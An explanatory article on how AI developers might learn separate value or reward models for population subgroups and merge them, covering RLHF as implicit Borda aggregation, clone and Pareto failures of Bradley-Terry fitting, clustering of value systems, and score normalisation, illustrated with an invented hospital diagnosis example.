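# Merging value models learned from different subgroups, and deciding the conflicts between them

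## What is being merged, and what consistent and coherent mean

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on people's judgments about which answers are better. People differ in those judgments, often along lines such as country, age or religion, but a developer usually wants one system that acts in one way. Developers could learn a separate model of what is good or acceptable from each group, then merge the models. Merging draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

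A *value model* is any learned representation of what a person or group considers good or acceptable. A *subgroup* is a part of the population that gets its own value model, either because its members share a trait such as country or because they make similar choices. A *merge rule* combines the subgroups' value models into a single value model, ranking of the options, or way of acting. *Adjudication* means deciding a case on which the subgroups' models conflict. No developer is known to run such a procedure from end to end. Researchers have proved theorems about some of the steps and tested others on a small scale, and the remaining steps have only been proposed.

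Take an invented case, the diagnosis example. A hospital's AI assistant has to deal with a patient's grave diagnosis. It can tell the patient everything (Tell), tell her only what she asks for (Ask), or let the family decide (Family). Three subgroups score the options from 0, the worst, to 10, the best:

| Subgroup | Share of people | Tell | Ask | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10 | 5 | 0 |
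| B | 35% | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 25% | 9 | 3 | 10 |

Reasonable merge rules will disagree about what the assistant should do.

### From people's choices to a system's behaviour

Most developers do not learn group by group. Their usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out step by step. Annotators, the people who judge a system's answers, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a *reward model*, a function $r$ that gives every response a number, so that the numbers predict the picks. The link between the two is usually the Bradley-Terry formula:

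$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If the reward for $y$ is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if higher by 3, about 95%. Fitting means finding the $r$ that makes the recorded picks most probable.

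The last step produces the *policy*, the rule that determines what the system does in each situation, or the probability of each thing it might do. Training raises the average reward of the policy's responses, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting language model. At the theoretical optimum, the new probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the starting model times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets how much weight training gives to reward relative to the penalty.

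That exponential can nearly remove a minority's preference from the system's behaviour without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose, as in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), that 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like answers with careful caveats. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices between two such answers scores the direct one higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If the starting model produced both equally often, the trained policy gives the direct answer 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 98% of the time at $\beta = 10$. (Both values of $\beta$ are only for illustration.)

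Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to pooled training's assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noise around a common truth. When people really do disagree, fitting one reward model already merges their views and hides the rule used to settle the disagreement.

### Why learn group by group

Disagreement of this kind is common, even over everyday requests. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses curated to span known differences in values, such as tradition versus secular reason, and their preferences varied widely within every country. The team also ran 21 language models on the same prompts. The models' answers clustered at the secular and individualist end, and their English answers matched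 only 41% of the human preference scores. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and the UK converse with 28 models, and found that age was the main demographic factor in how people's rankings of the models differed.

The evidence that separate models capture such differences is less impressive. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) started from a general reward model and tuned copies of it on choices from seven countries. Averaged over the countries, the general model predicted 58.55% of the choices held back for testing, where random guessing would get 50%. Plain tuning on each country's data raised this to 62.12%, and the best version of the paper's own method raised it to 63.42%. For South Africa, plain tuning lowered accuracy from 64.06% to 61.80%.

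The theoretical case is firmer. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) defines a subgroup's alignment gap as how far the policy from single-reward training falls short of the best policy for that subgroup, measured by the subgroup's true reward function. The paper's impossibility result is that a single reward model cannot accurately reflect a subgroup whose preferences are distinctive or whose share of the data is small.

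None of this establishes that merging is the right remedy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues against it, and for many requests that seems right. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, and a personalised chatbot can serve each of them without making the other worse off. The diagnosis example is different, because the patient and her relatives may belong to different subgroups and the assistant's one act affects them all. Merging is useful in cases like this, where a single act or rule binds people who disagree.

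Learning separate models does not by itself protect a minority. A merge rule that averages the models, weighted by subgroup size, and then picks the highest-scoring option can override the 40% as completely as pooled training did. But separate models record the disagreement before anyone resolves it, so the developer has to choose a rule and can be asked to defend it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) considers a majority and a minority of annotators with very different preferences, a case relevant to whether developers should add an intermediate step before the final calculation. Learning a set of subgroup models is one such step.

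### Three forms of value model

The first and most common form is a reward model. In the diagnosis example, subgroup A's reward model is the function that returns 10 for Tell, 5 for Ask and 0 for Family, without reasons for the scores. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) listed ways people can communicate values besides choosing between options, including stated preferences, moral principles and social norms. They suspected that such choices had become the main method largely because the algorithms for them were convenient and had worked.

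A *value system* has two parts: how far each option serves each named value, and how much each value weighs. For example, telling the truth might serve honesty fully and kindness poorly, and honesty might count for 70%. The first part, called the *grounding*, defines what a word like kindness means for concrete options. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing. Each friend rates both options from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. The second friend rates the private car 6, 3 and 3, and sharing 2, 5 and 5. His weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results gives 3.6 for the private car and 4.4 for sharing, so he prefers sharing.

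The grounding deserves separate attention because it can be the whole source of a conflict, as it is between the first and fourth friends. The first rates the private car 7 on every value and sharing 1, and the fourth does the reverse. Their weights also differ, but under any weights the first would still score the private car 7 and the fourth would still score it 1. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives a starker case, in which two people both put security first, but one takes it to mean widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. A merged system would still rank security first, but its idea of security might match neither person's.

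Some methods avoid this difficulty by assuming that people nearly agree about what values mean. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) make this assumption and learn one grounding for a whole society, with separate weights for each cluster of people. They cite medicine as a field where the assumption holds. It may hold for much of medicine, though one family could plausibly take "respect" to mean full disclosure and another to mean silence.

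The third form is a set of principles, for instance "tell patients what they ask to know, and no more". A *constitution* is a written list of principles that developers use to judge or train an AI system. People can read and dispute it, which is hard to do with a reward model. But Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself produced by aggregating principles, and that somebody must still use discretion when two of them conflict.

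### Consistency, coherence and the Pareto condition

A merged system can contradict itself whether or not it is fair. A system is *consistent* if it contains no contradiction, meaning no circular ranking and no set of verdicts that cannot all hold.

Majority preferences can easily form a circle even when each person's ranking is orderly. Suppose one third of people rank x over y over z, another third y over z over x, and the rest z over x over y. Two-thirds majorities then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, a pattern that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls a cycle. A system that followed the majority would have no best option to choose. The economist Kenneth Arrow required, among other things, that any procedure for combining preferences avoid cycles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains.

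Verdicts can also be logically inconsistent. For example, an assistant cannot consistently hold that it should tell patients whatever they ask, that this patient has asked how long she will live, and that it should not tell her. Belief merging studies how to combine several sets of statements into a single consistent one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*). List (2013) points out in *Notes to Social Choice Theory* that consistency can also depend on outside constraints, such as a legal doctrine. "This patient is of sound mind" and "her family decides" are logically compatible, but they conflict under a law that gives every patient of sound mind the decision.

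*Coherence* is stronger than consistency. It requires verdicts across cases, risks and times to follow from one ranking or one set of principles. An assistant might tell cancer patients everything and heart patients nothing, although none of its principles distinguishes between them. Its ranking of the options has no cycle in either case, so it is consistent, but it is not coherent. The same is true of an assistant that prefers Tell to Family when the outcomes are certain but prefers a 50% chance of Family to a 50% chance of Tell with everything else equal, or one that reverses its decision overnight when nothing has changed.

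The *Pareto condition* requires that if every subgroup prefers one option to another, the merged system ranks them the same way. Suppose the hospital added a fourth option, lying to both the patient and her family, and all three subgroups scored it below Ask. A merged system that ranked lying above Ask would violate the condition, even if its ranking were consistent, with no circles.

Authors use "consistent" and "coherent" in different senses. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), an annotator is consistent if her answers stay the same over time and when the framing or order changes. Perfectly consistent annotators can still produce a majority cycle. Abia and colleagues call a value coherent if it does not support both doing something and not doing it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use "coherence" for how well a common grounding fits the members' own groundings. They calculate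 it as 1 minus the average share of compared pairs on which a member's grounding disagrees with the common one. If three members disagree with the common grounding on 0%, 10% and 20% of their pairs, its coherence is 0.9. A grounding can score well on this measure and still belong to a system that is incoherent in Abia and colleagues' stronger sense. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice uses "coherent" more loosely to describe collective preferences or judgments.

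### The three steps, and where a merge can happen

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into three steps. *Identification* finds the values that matter in a given context. *Estimation* uses people's choices and the reasons they give to work out how each person ranks or weighs those values. *Aggregation* combines the individual value systems into one for the society.

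An error in one step can look like an error in another. Liscio and colleagues imagine Amber, who takes part in an online debate about COVID-19 rules and whose estimated value system differs noticeably from society's. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, or the software may have misread her behaviour. She may also dispute that she differs from society, in which case the aggregation needs rechecking. Or she may be in a minority, and there is no error. Liscio and colleagues warn that people may cluster around several consensuses, so a single consensus might represent nobody.

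Aggregation is the least developed step for value systems in the strict sense, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues knew of only one earlier line of work on it. It is difficult partly because a merge has to combine more than a ranking. Abia and colleagues point out that it must also cover the weights and, where people's groundings differ, the groundings. One option they suggest is to choose the merged system whose decisions are closest to those of the individual systems.

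Other forms of value model can be merged at other points. A developer can combine *scores*, turning the three numbers for each option in the diagnosis example into one. A developer can instead combine *votes*, which need only reflect each subgroup's order of preference. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses voting. It learns a personal reward model for each annotator, as a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions, and treats the resulting models as potential members of a jury. A developer can also merge the subgroups' neural networks into one by combining their *network weights*, the millions or billions of numbers inside a trained network (unrelated to the weights in a value system). If the value models contain explicit *rules*, such as "if the patient cannot decide, the family does", the merge has to combine these statements and keep them free of contradiction. Finally, a developer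 can look for *principles* that several value models share, write them down as a constitution and train one system on it.

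## Learning a separate value model for each subgroup

Fitting a single reward model to everyone's choices implicitly merges their preferences. In an idealised setting, it merges them by the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option more points the higher people rank it.

### What one pooled model computes

Halpern and colleagues give the result with a short proof. Fix one prompt, and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random rival:

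$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

If the developer knows the true share of people who prefer each response in every pair, and the reward model can assign any number to each response, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses exactly by their Borda scores.

To see why, take the derivative of the fitting loss with respect to the reward of one response $y$:

$$D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

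At the best fit this is zero, so the average of $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$ over rivals equals $\mathrm{Borda}(y)$. That average depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$ and increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward, and vice versa.

In the diagnosis example, if the three options are drawn equally often, the rule is equivalent to giving 2 points to a person's first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the last. Tell scores 1.05 (0.40 × 2 from subgroup A plus 0.25 × 1 from subgroup C), Ask scores 1.10 and Family scores 0.85. Ask wins even though 65% of people prefer Tell to Ask, because 75% prefer Ask to Family and only 40% prefer Tell to Family.

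The fitted reward for Ask is about 0.07 higher than for Tell and 0.34 higher than for Family. If the starting model chose all three equally often, training at $\beta = 10$ would lead it to choose Ask about 65% of the time, Tell 33% and Family only 2%, even though 60% of people prefer Family to Tell.

Ask may well be a sensible choice for a hospital, since fewer people put it last than either of the others. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda generally rewards broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority, and its critics complain that it favours bland options. But a small change in data cleaning can replace Borda with a different rule. Many developers reduce the picks on each pair to a single majority verdict before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the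 diagnosis example, the majorities form a cycle, so every option wins one contest and all three tie.

### Paraphrases and unanimous preferences

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses are in the sample. This matters for language models because their answers to a prompt tend to express a few positions in many wordings. Suppose the sample contains several wordings of one option, and people split evenly between them. Each figure below is the average number of other responses that a single wording beats.

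| Responses in the sample | Tell | Ask | Family | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording of each | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.85 | Ask |
| Two wordings of Ask | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.10 | Tell |
| Four wordings of Tell | 2.55 | 2.15 | 2.65 | Family |

Each option wins once, even though nobody's opinion changes from one row to the next. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that standard Bradley-Terry learning has this weakness in general. It is not robust to approximate clones. Under a robust method, when a developer adds a response close enough to an existing one, the two get nearly the same reward and the other rewards hardly change.

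Procaccia and colleagues also found a fix. They weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate, and multiply each comparison by the weights of both responses. Two wordings of Ask then split the weight that a single wording would get. If the three options take up equally large regions, Ask wins again.

The repair requires someone to choose a measure of distance between responses, and it assumes that people's preferences change smoothly as a response changes. A measure based on wording could place "tell her" and "do not tell her" close together, even if people strongly prefer one to the other.

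The other fault comes from the form of the reward model. If each response's score can be set independently, the fitted model always gives a unanimously preferred response the higher score. But real reward models compute scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues for the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. For a broad family of fitting losses that includes Bradley-Terry's, there are populations in which everyone prefers one response to another, but the fitted model gives the preferred response a lower score. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models.

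A small invented case shows the mechanism. Four replies to the patient differ in how many facts they disclose and how clear they are.

| Reply | Facts | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Vague | 1 | −1 |
| Full | 10 | 0 |
| Full, clearer | 10 | 0.1 |

Sixty per cent of people want as many facts as possible and 40% want as few as possible. Everyone prefers the clearer of two replies with the same number of facts. Fitting a weighted sum of facts and clarity to all six pairs gives weights of about 0.047 per fact and −0.060 per point of clarity. The clearer of the two full replies therefore scores lower, even though everyone prefers it.

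The vague reply causes the error. It beats None by 60 to 40, the same margin as the full reply, which has ten times as many facts. A small reward per fact cannot explain the equal margins, so the fit treats low clarity as desirable. The pair on which everyone agrees should correct this, but its two replies differ so little in clarity that it barely affects the loss.

Learning a separate model for each subgroup does not remove either fault, because each model is still fitted to the pooled choices of the subgroup's members. But the hidden rule has little effect if those members mostly agree, so the benefit of separate models depends on how the developer draws the groups.

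### One model per demographic group

The simplest method is to record a trait such as gender or country, divide people's choices by that trait, and fit a separate model to each group. Small groups have little data, so developers often tune a copy of a general model for each group instead. Oh and colleagues tested this approach on seven countries and found a modest gain.

The groups don't have to share their data. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) had several groups jointly train a preference predictor. Each group computed updates on its own data, and a server averaged them, which is already a partial merge.

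In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of group affects the finished system. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

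The team then trained separate systems on the ratings of women and men, of liberals and conservatives, and of White and Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without first fitting a separate reward model. They repeated this on seven language models and had GPT-4o-mini score the outputs.

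| Ratings compared | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant. None of the systems differed detectably on the quality its training ratings did not cover. So groups differ enough to change the trained system, but only slightly, by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points.

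It is also unclear whose values the systems learned. Conservatives rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, yet the systems trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower on it. One possible reason is that generous raters separate good responses from bad ones less sharply. Another is that the scores, which came from GPT-4o-mini, reflect a view of emotional awareness closer to the liberals'. Ali and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but that does not establish whether conservatives would prefer the system trained on their own ratings, which is the more important test for a developer who wants to represent groups.

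How disagreement among raters was handled had a bigger effect than gender. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untuned model, while training on majority verdicts cut it by 0.158. Training only on cases with full agreement cut it by 0.039, although some of that shortfall may reflect having less data.

### Finding the groups in people's choices

Demographic labels may not match who agrees with whom, so a developer can instead group people by the choices they make. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) learn the groups and their value systems together in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. Their method takes a list of values, each person's choices between pairs of options, and comparisons of which option in each pair better serves each value. It learns one grounding shared by everyone, which scores how well an option serves each value.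 It also learns several sets of weights on the values and assigns each person to one of those sets.

Two measures pull against each other. *Representativeness* is the share of a person's choices that the value system of their cluster predicts, averaged over people. *Conciseness* is the share of choices on which the two most similar clusters disagree. More clusters usually raise the first and lower the second, so the method looks for the largest value of

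$$\frac{\text{conciseness}}{1 - \text{representativeness}}$$

among solutions whose grounding fits the value comparisons as well as possible. The search goes like this:

1. Assign each person to the cluster whose value system currently predicts their choices best.
2. Adjust each cluster's weights to predict its members' choices better, while pushing the two most similar clusters apart. Adjust the shared grounding at the same time, under a penalty that grows whenever the grounding falls below the best fit reached so far.
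3. Repeat both steps. *MaxMin-RLHF* alternates in the same way, but without named values.
4. Keep a pool of promising solutions, since the alternation can get stuck. Now and then add or remove a cluster or disturb the numbers at random, then run the earlier steps again.

The team tried this on real choices by 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had picked between two routes nine times. The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. With three clusters the average result over ten runs was:

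| Cluster | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, yet business travellers made up 23% of the time cluster and 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost cluster and 8% of the sample. This is decent evidence that the clusters reflect real differences between travellers.

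The gain in prediction is less impressive. A single value system for everyone already predicted 80.7% of choices, and using three raised this to 84.5%, or about a third of one more correct prediction per traveller. We would expect some rise anyway, because each person is assigned to whichever model fits best. The developer also largely determines the number of clusters. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues set a maximum in each run, from 2 up to 12, and the algorithm always used the maximum. The ratio above was highest with two clusters, but they preferred three because two predicted hardly better than one.

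The grounding is also a problem, because nobody asked the travellers what comfort meant to them. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of cases where that test gave no answer, nothing constrained how the model scored comfort. When the researchers allowed only one cluster, nearly all the weight went to comfort, and they suspect that this lack of constraint was the reason. The learned comfort value may therefore partly reflect whatever predicted the travellers' choices, whether or not it was related to comfort.

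In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to sequences of actions. The system now also learns a policy for each cluster, asks people to compare examples of the policies' behaviour, and uses their answers to revise both the clusters and the policies. The tests used simulated people, so the researchers knew each person's true value system. In one test, 15 firefighters with five different value systems balanced professionalism (best practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). The method found four clusters in eight of the ten runs and five in the other two. On average, it correctly predicted 96.8% of the comparisons held back for testing.

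In the other test, a car had to balance safety, comfort and reaching its destination. The 28 simulated people held 14 value systems between them. The method found only four to six clusters, but still predicted 90.8% of the held-back comparisons, compared with 77.1% for the 2025 algorithm.

Models that predicted comparisons well did not always produce good policies. In the firefighter test, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found that on average only 47.1% of the clusters' policies were on the true Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot do better on one value without doing worse on another. The rest were close to it. Two clusters with different preferences sometimes ended up with the same policy, and results varied noticeably from run to run.

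### A set of reward models without named groups

Clustering requires several choices from each person and a record of who made each choice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a weighted set of reward models without that record, using only the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

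In the diagnosis example, reward models for A, B and C with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 are perfectly calibrated, reproducing the 65% for Tell over Ask, the 75% for Ask over Family and the 60% for Family over Tell. No other mix of strict rankings would do so. The three percentages add up to 200%, so the rankings in any mix that reproduces them must agree with two of the three majorities on average. The rankings of A, B and C each agree with two, and the other three possible rankings each agree with only one.

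The share of people who prefer each option in a pair usually doesn't identify the groups. If half of people rank Tell over Ask over Family and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank Ask over Family over Tell and half the reverse, or if everyone is indifferent. A calibrated set therefore matches the population on every pair but may still contain the wrong groups. One comparison from each annotator is not enough to recover the mix of preferences, but Halpern and colleagues report that two are enough, under mild conditions, in models where rewards are weighted sums of features.

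The set can be small even for a large population. If we draw $k$ people at random and weight them equally, then on any pair, the expected squared gap between the share of them who prefer a given option and the population's share is at most $1/(4k)$. Some set of $k$ people must therefore have an average squared gap no larger than that over all pairs. With 25 people, the typical gap is at most 10 percentage points. This set may include outliers, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* proves that a small set can come close to calibration without them. In its experiments, a practical training method improved calibration.

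### How the boundaries change the result

Suppose a developer puts subgroups A and C of the diagnosis example into a single group, perhaps because both come from the same country. A pooled reward model gives Tell 1.62 points, Family 0.77 and Ask 0.62, so it ranks Family above Ask. But the members from A, who make up 62% of the group, all prefer Ask to Family, and no one could tell this from the group's model alone.

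This kind of hidden disagreement is normal in real demographic groups. Ali and colleagues measured how far members of each group agreed about toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The values ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so a model of "what conservatives find toxic" leaves out much disagreement among them. Zhang and colleagues' survey showed that countries are no more uniform.

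The boundaries also affect any later merge that counts each group once. If A, B and C each cast one ranking, scored 2, 1 and 0 points as before, all three options tie at 3 points. If the developer then splits A by age and both halves keep A's ranking, that ranking counts twice, and Tell wins with 5 points to Ask's 4 and Family's 3. Splitting B instead makes Ask win, and splitting C makes Family win. The developer can therefore pick the winner by choosing which group to split, even though no one has changed their mind.

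Weighting each group by its size stops this trick, because two halves that agree carry the same total weight as the whole. But the winner can still depend on where the boundaries are drawn. With size weights and three separate groups, Ask wins, as it did in the pooled fit. If A and C are joined, their shared model ranks Tell over Family over Ask, with a weight of 0.65. Tell then wins with 1.30 points, against 1.00 for Family and 0.70 for Ask. Under size weights, small groups also lose whatever protection they gained from counting as much as large ones.

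Clustering people by their choices should leave less disagreement inside each group, but it does not determine the number of groups. In the Swiss train data, the 38 travellers who cared mainly about cost were a tenth of the sample. If a merge weighted each cluster equally, they would get a third of the total weight with a limit of three clusters, and no separate weight with a limit of one.

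## Putting the models on a common scale and adding them up

The simplest way to merge the subgroups' models is to add up their scores, weighted by each group's share of people. In the diagnosis example, Tell gets 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 6.60. Ask gets 6.25 and Family 4.60, so the assistant would tell the patient everything.

Doubling all of subgroup B's scores doesn't change how B ranks the options, but the totals become 6.95 for Tell, 9.75 for Ask and 6.70 for Family, so Ask wins. Raising B's scores by 12% would have been enough. The total is therefore meaningful only if a point on B's scale is worth as much as a point on A's or C's, and developers can't check this with the choices they usually collect.

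### What people's choices leave open

People's choices can only narrow down a reward model to a set of models that all predict those same choices. How much those models can differ depends on what people choose between and how reliably they choose.

| Kind of choice | Changes to the scores that predict the same choices |
|---|---|
| Between certain options, with no errors | Any change that keeps the order |
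| Between gambles over the options | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number |
| Between certain options, with errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula | Adding a constant |

The second row comes from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built on a short list of axioms. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms, we can give each outcome a score, called its *utility*, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average score. If she is indifferent between Ask for certain and a coin toss between Tell and Family, the utility of Ask is halfway between the utilities of Tell and Family. But her preferences don't determine the scale, so halfway could be 5 on a scale of 10 or 50 on a scale of 100.

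The third row gives every group the same unit, because a gap of 1 in a Bradley-Terry model always means that people pick the higher-scoring option 73% of the time. But that unit measures how predictable the choices are rather than how strongly people feel. If 95% of a group prefer Ask, the fitted gap is 2.9 even if they hardly care, while a group in which 60% desperately want Tell gets a gap of only 0.4. If a whole group picks the same option every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the gap the model actually learns depends on when training stopped or how heavily the developer penalised large scores.

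The free constant doesn't change the order of the totals. Adding 100 to all of C's scores, for example, adds 25 to every total. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses this to set each person's average score to zero, which changes neither individual nor combined rankings. But *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, each kind has its own free constant, and a poem's score can't be compared with a recipe's. The constants also matter for any merge rule that depends on which group is worst off.

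Strength of preference can even be missing from the data altogether. Suppose a fifth of people prefer Tell to Ask by 5 points and the rest prefer Ask by half a point. If everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, they pick Tell almost exactly half the time, as a population with no preference would. Yet the average gap is 0.6 points in favour of Tell in the first population and zero in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that such examples exist unless the chance of picking an option rises linearly with the gap in reward. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), this is why standard RLHF and DPO cannot find the policy with the highest average reward when people's preferences differ.

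### Normalising the scores

Developers can force the models onto one scale. *Range normalisation* sets each group's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. *Variance normalisation* subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, so that every group's scores have the same spread. The share-weighted totals in the diagnosis example are then:

| Scores | Tell | Ask | Family | Winner |
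|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.60 | 6.25 | 4.60 | Tell |
| B's scores doubled | 6.95 | 9.75 | 6.70 | Ask |
| Range-normalised | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.44 | Tell |
| Variance-normalised | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.24 | Tell |

Doubling B's scores no longer has any effect under either method, but each makes its own assumption about how people compare. Range normalisation assumes that the step from worst to best matters equally to every group. If the diagnosis is a question of conscience for A and a matter of taste for B, the normalised scores don't reflect that difference.

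Variance normalisation assumes instead that the typical difference between options matters equally to each group. The two methods give different results when a group's concern is concentrated on a few options. Suppose one group objects to a single option out of ten and is indifferent among the rest, while another group likes five and dislikes five. Under range normalisation, the gap between a liked and a disliked option is 1 for both groups. Under variance normalisation, it is 3.3 for the first group and 2 for the second, so an objection to one option counts for more than an objection to five.

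The results of both methods also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the hospital adds Delay, which means postponing the conversation for a month. A scores it −10 on its original scale, while B and C each score it 5. The range-normalised totals are now 0.65 for Ask, 0.64 for Family, 0.61 for Tell and 0.23 for Delay. Delay comes last and the original scores for the other three options haven't changed, but Tell has fallen from first among those three to last. A's low score for Delay widens its range, which shrinks the gap between its normalised scores for Tell and Ask. Adding Delay also makes Ask the winner under variance normalisation.

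The order of normalising and averaging also matters. Suppose 55% of a group score Tell 10 points above Ask and the other 45% score it 10 points below. The average gap is 1 point. If these are the only two options, range-normalising the group's model stretches that gap to the full scale, so a nearly even split counts as much as unanimity. Normalising each person's scores before averaging avoids this, but it requires a model of each person.

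Normalising scores separately for each prompt gives every group equal weight in every decision, including those it barely cares about. Normalising once over many prompts lets a group's scores spread widely on medical questions and hardly at all on recipes, which seems better to me, but only if the prompts are representative.

### Asking each person more than one question

Richer questions recover part of the missing intensity. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a developer can learn from one or two comparisons per person. They describe each person by a list of weights, $\theta$, on the features of a response, and her score for a response is the weighted sum of its features. They make two strong assumptions, that the squared weights in each list add up to 1 and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any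 chosen direction, such as "more facts and slightly less warmth".

Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average score. The developer asks each person about a pair that differs in a random direction $q$. Let $Q(q)$ be the share of people who prefer the response further along $q$. Then the average list of weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big]$$

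where $c$ is a known constant that depends only on the number of features. To see why, take one person and average all the directions she would accept. They lie on her side of the space, their sideways parts cancel, and the average points along her own list. Its length is $c$ for everyone, so averaging over people gives $c$ times the average list. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result above, because the extra assumptions rule out populations like the one in which a fifth of people feel ten times as strongly as the rest.

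One comparison still cannot show how divided people are. In one population, half the people might want more facts and half fewer, while nobody cares about warmth. In another, half might want warmth and half coolness, while nobody cares about facts. Every question would split both populations 50–50, but a reply full of facts would delight half of the first population and dismay the other half, while the second would be indifferent.

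Asking each person a second question distinguishes the two populations. The first question offers a reply with many more facts and slightly more warmth than its rival. The second offers one with many more facts and slightly less warmth. Each person in the first population answers both questions the same way, while everyone in the second gives opposite answers. This is why two comparisons per person can recover the whole mix of preferences. Ge and colleagues prove that a single graded comparison, in which people report only whether their preference exceeds some threshold of strength, can do the same, and that almost any threshold works.

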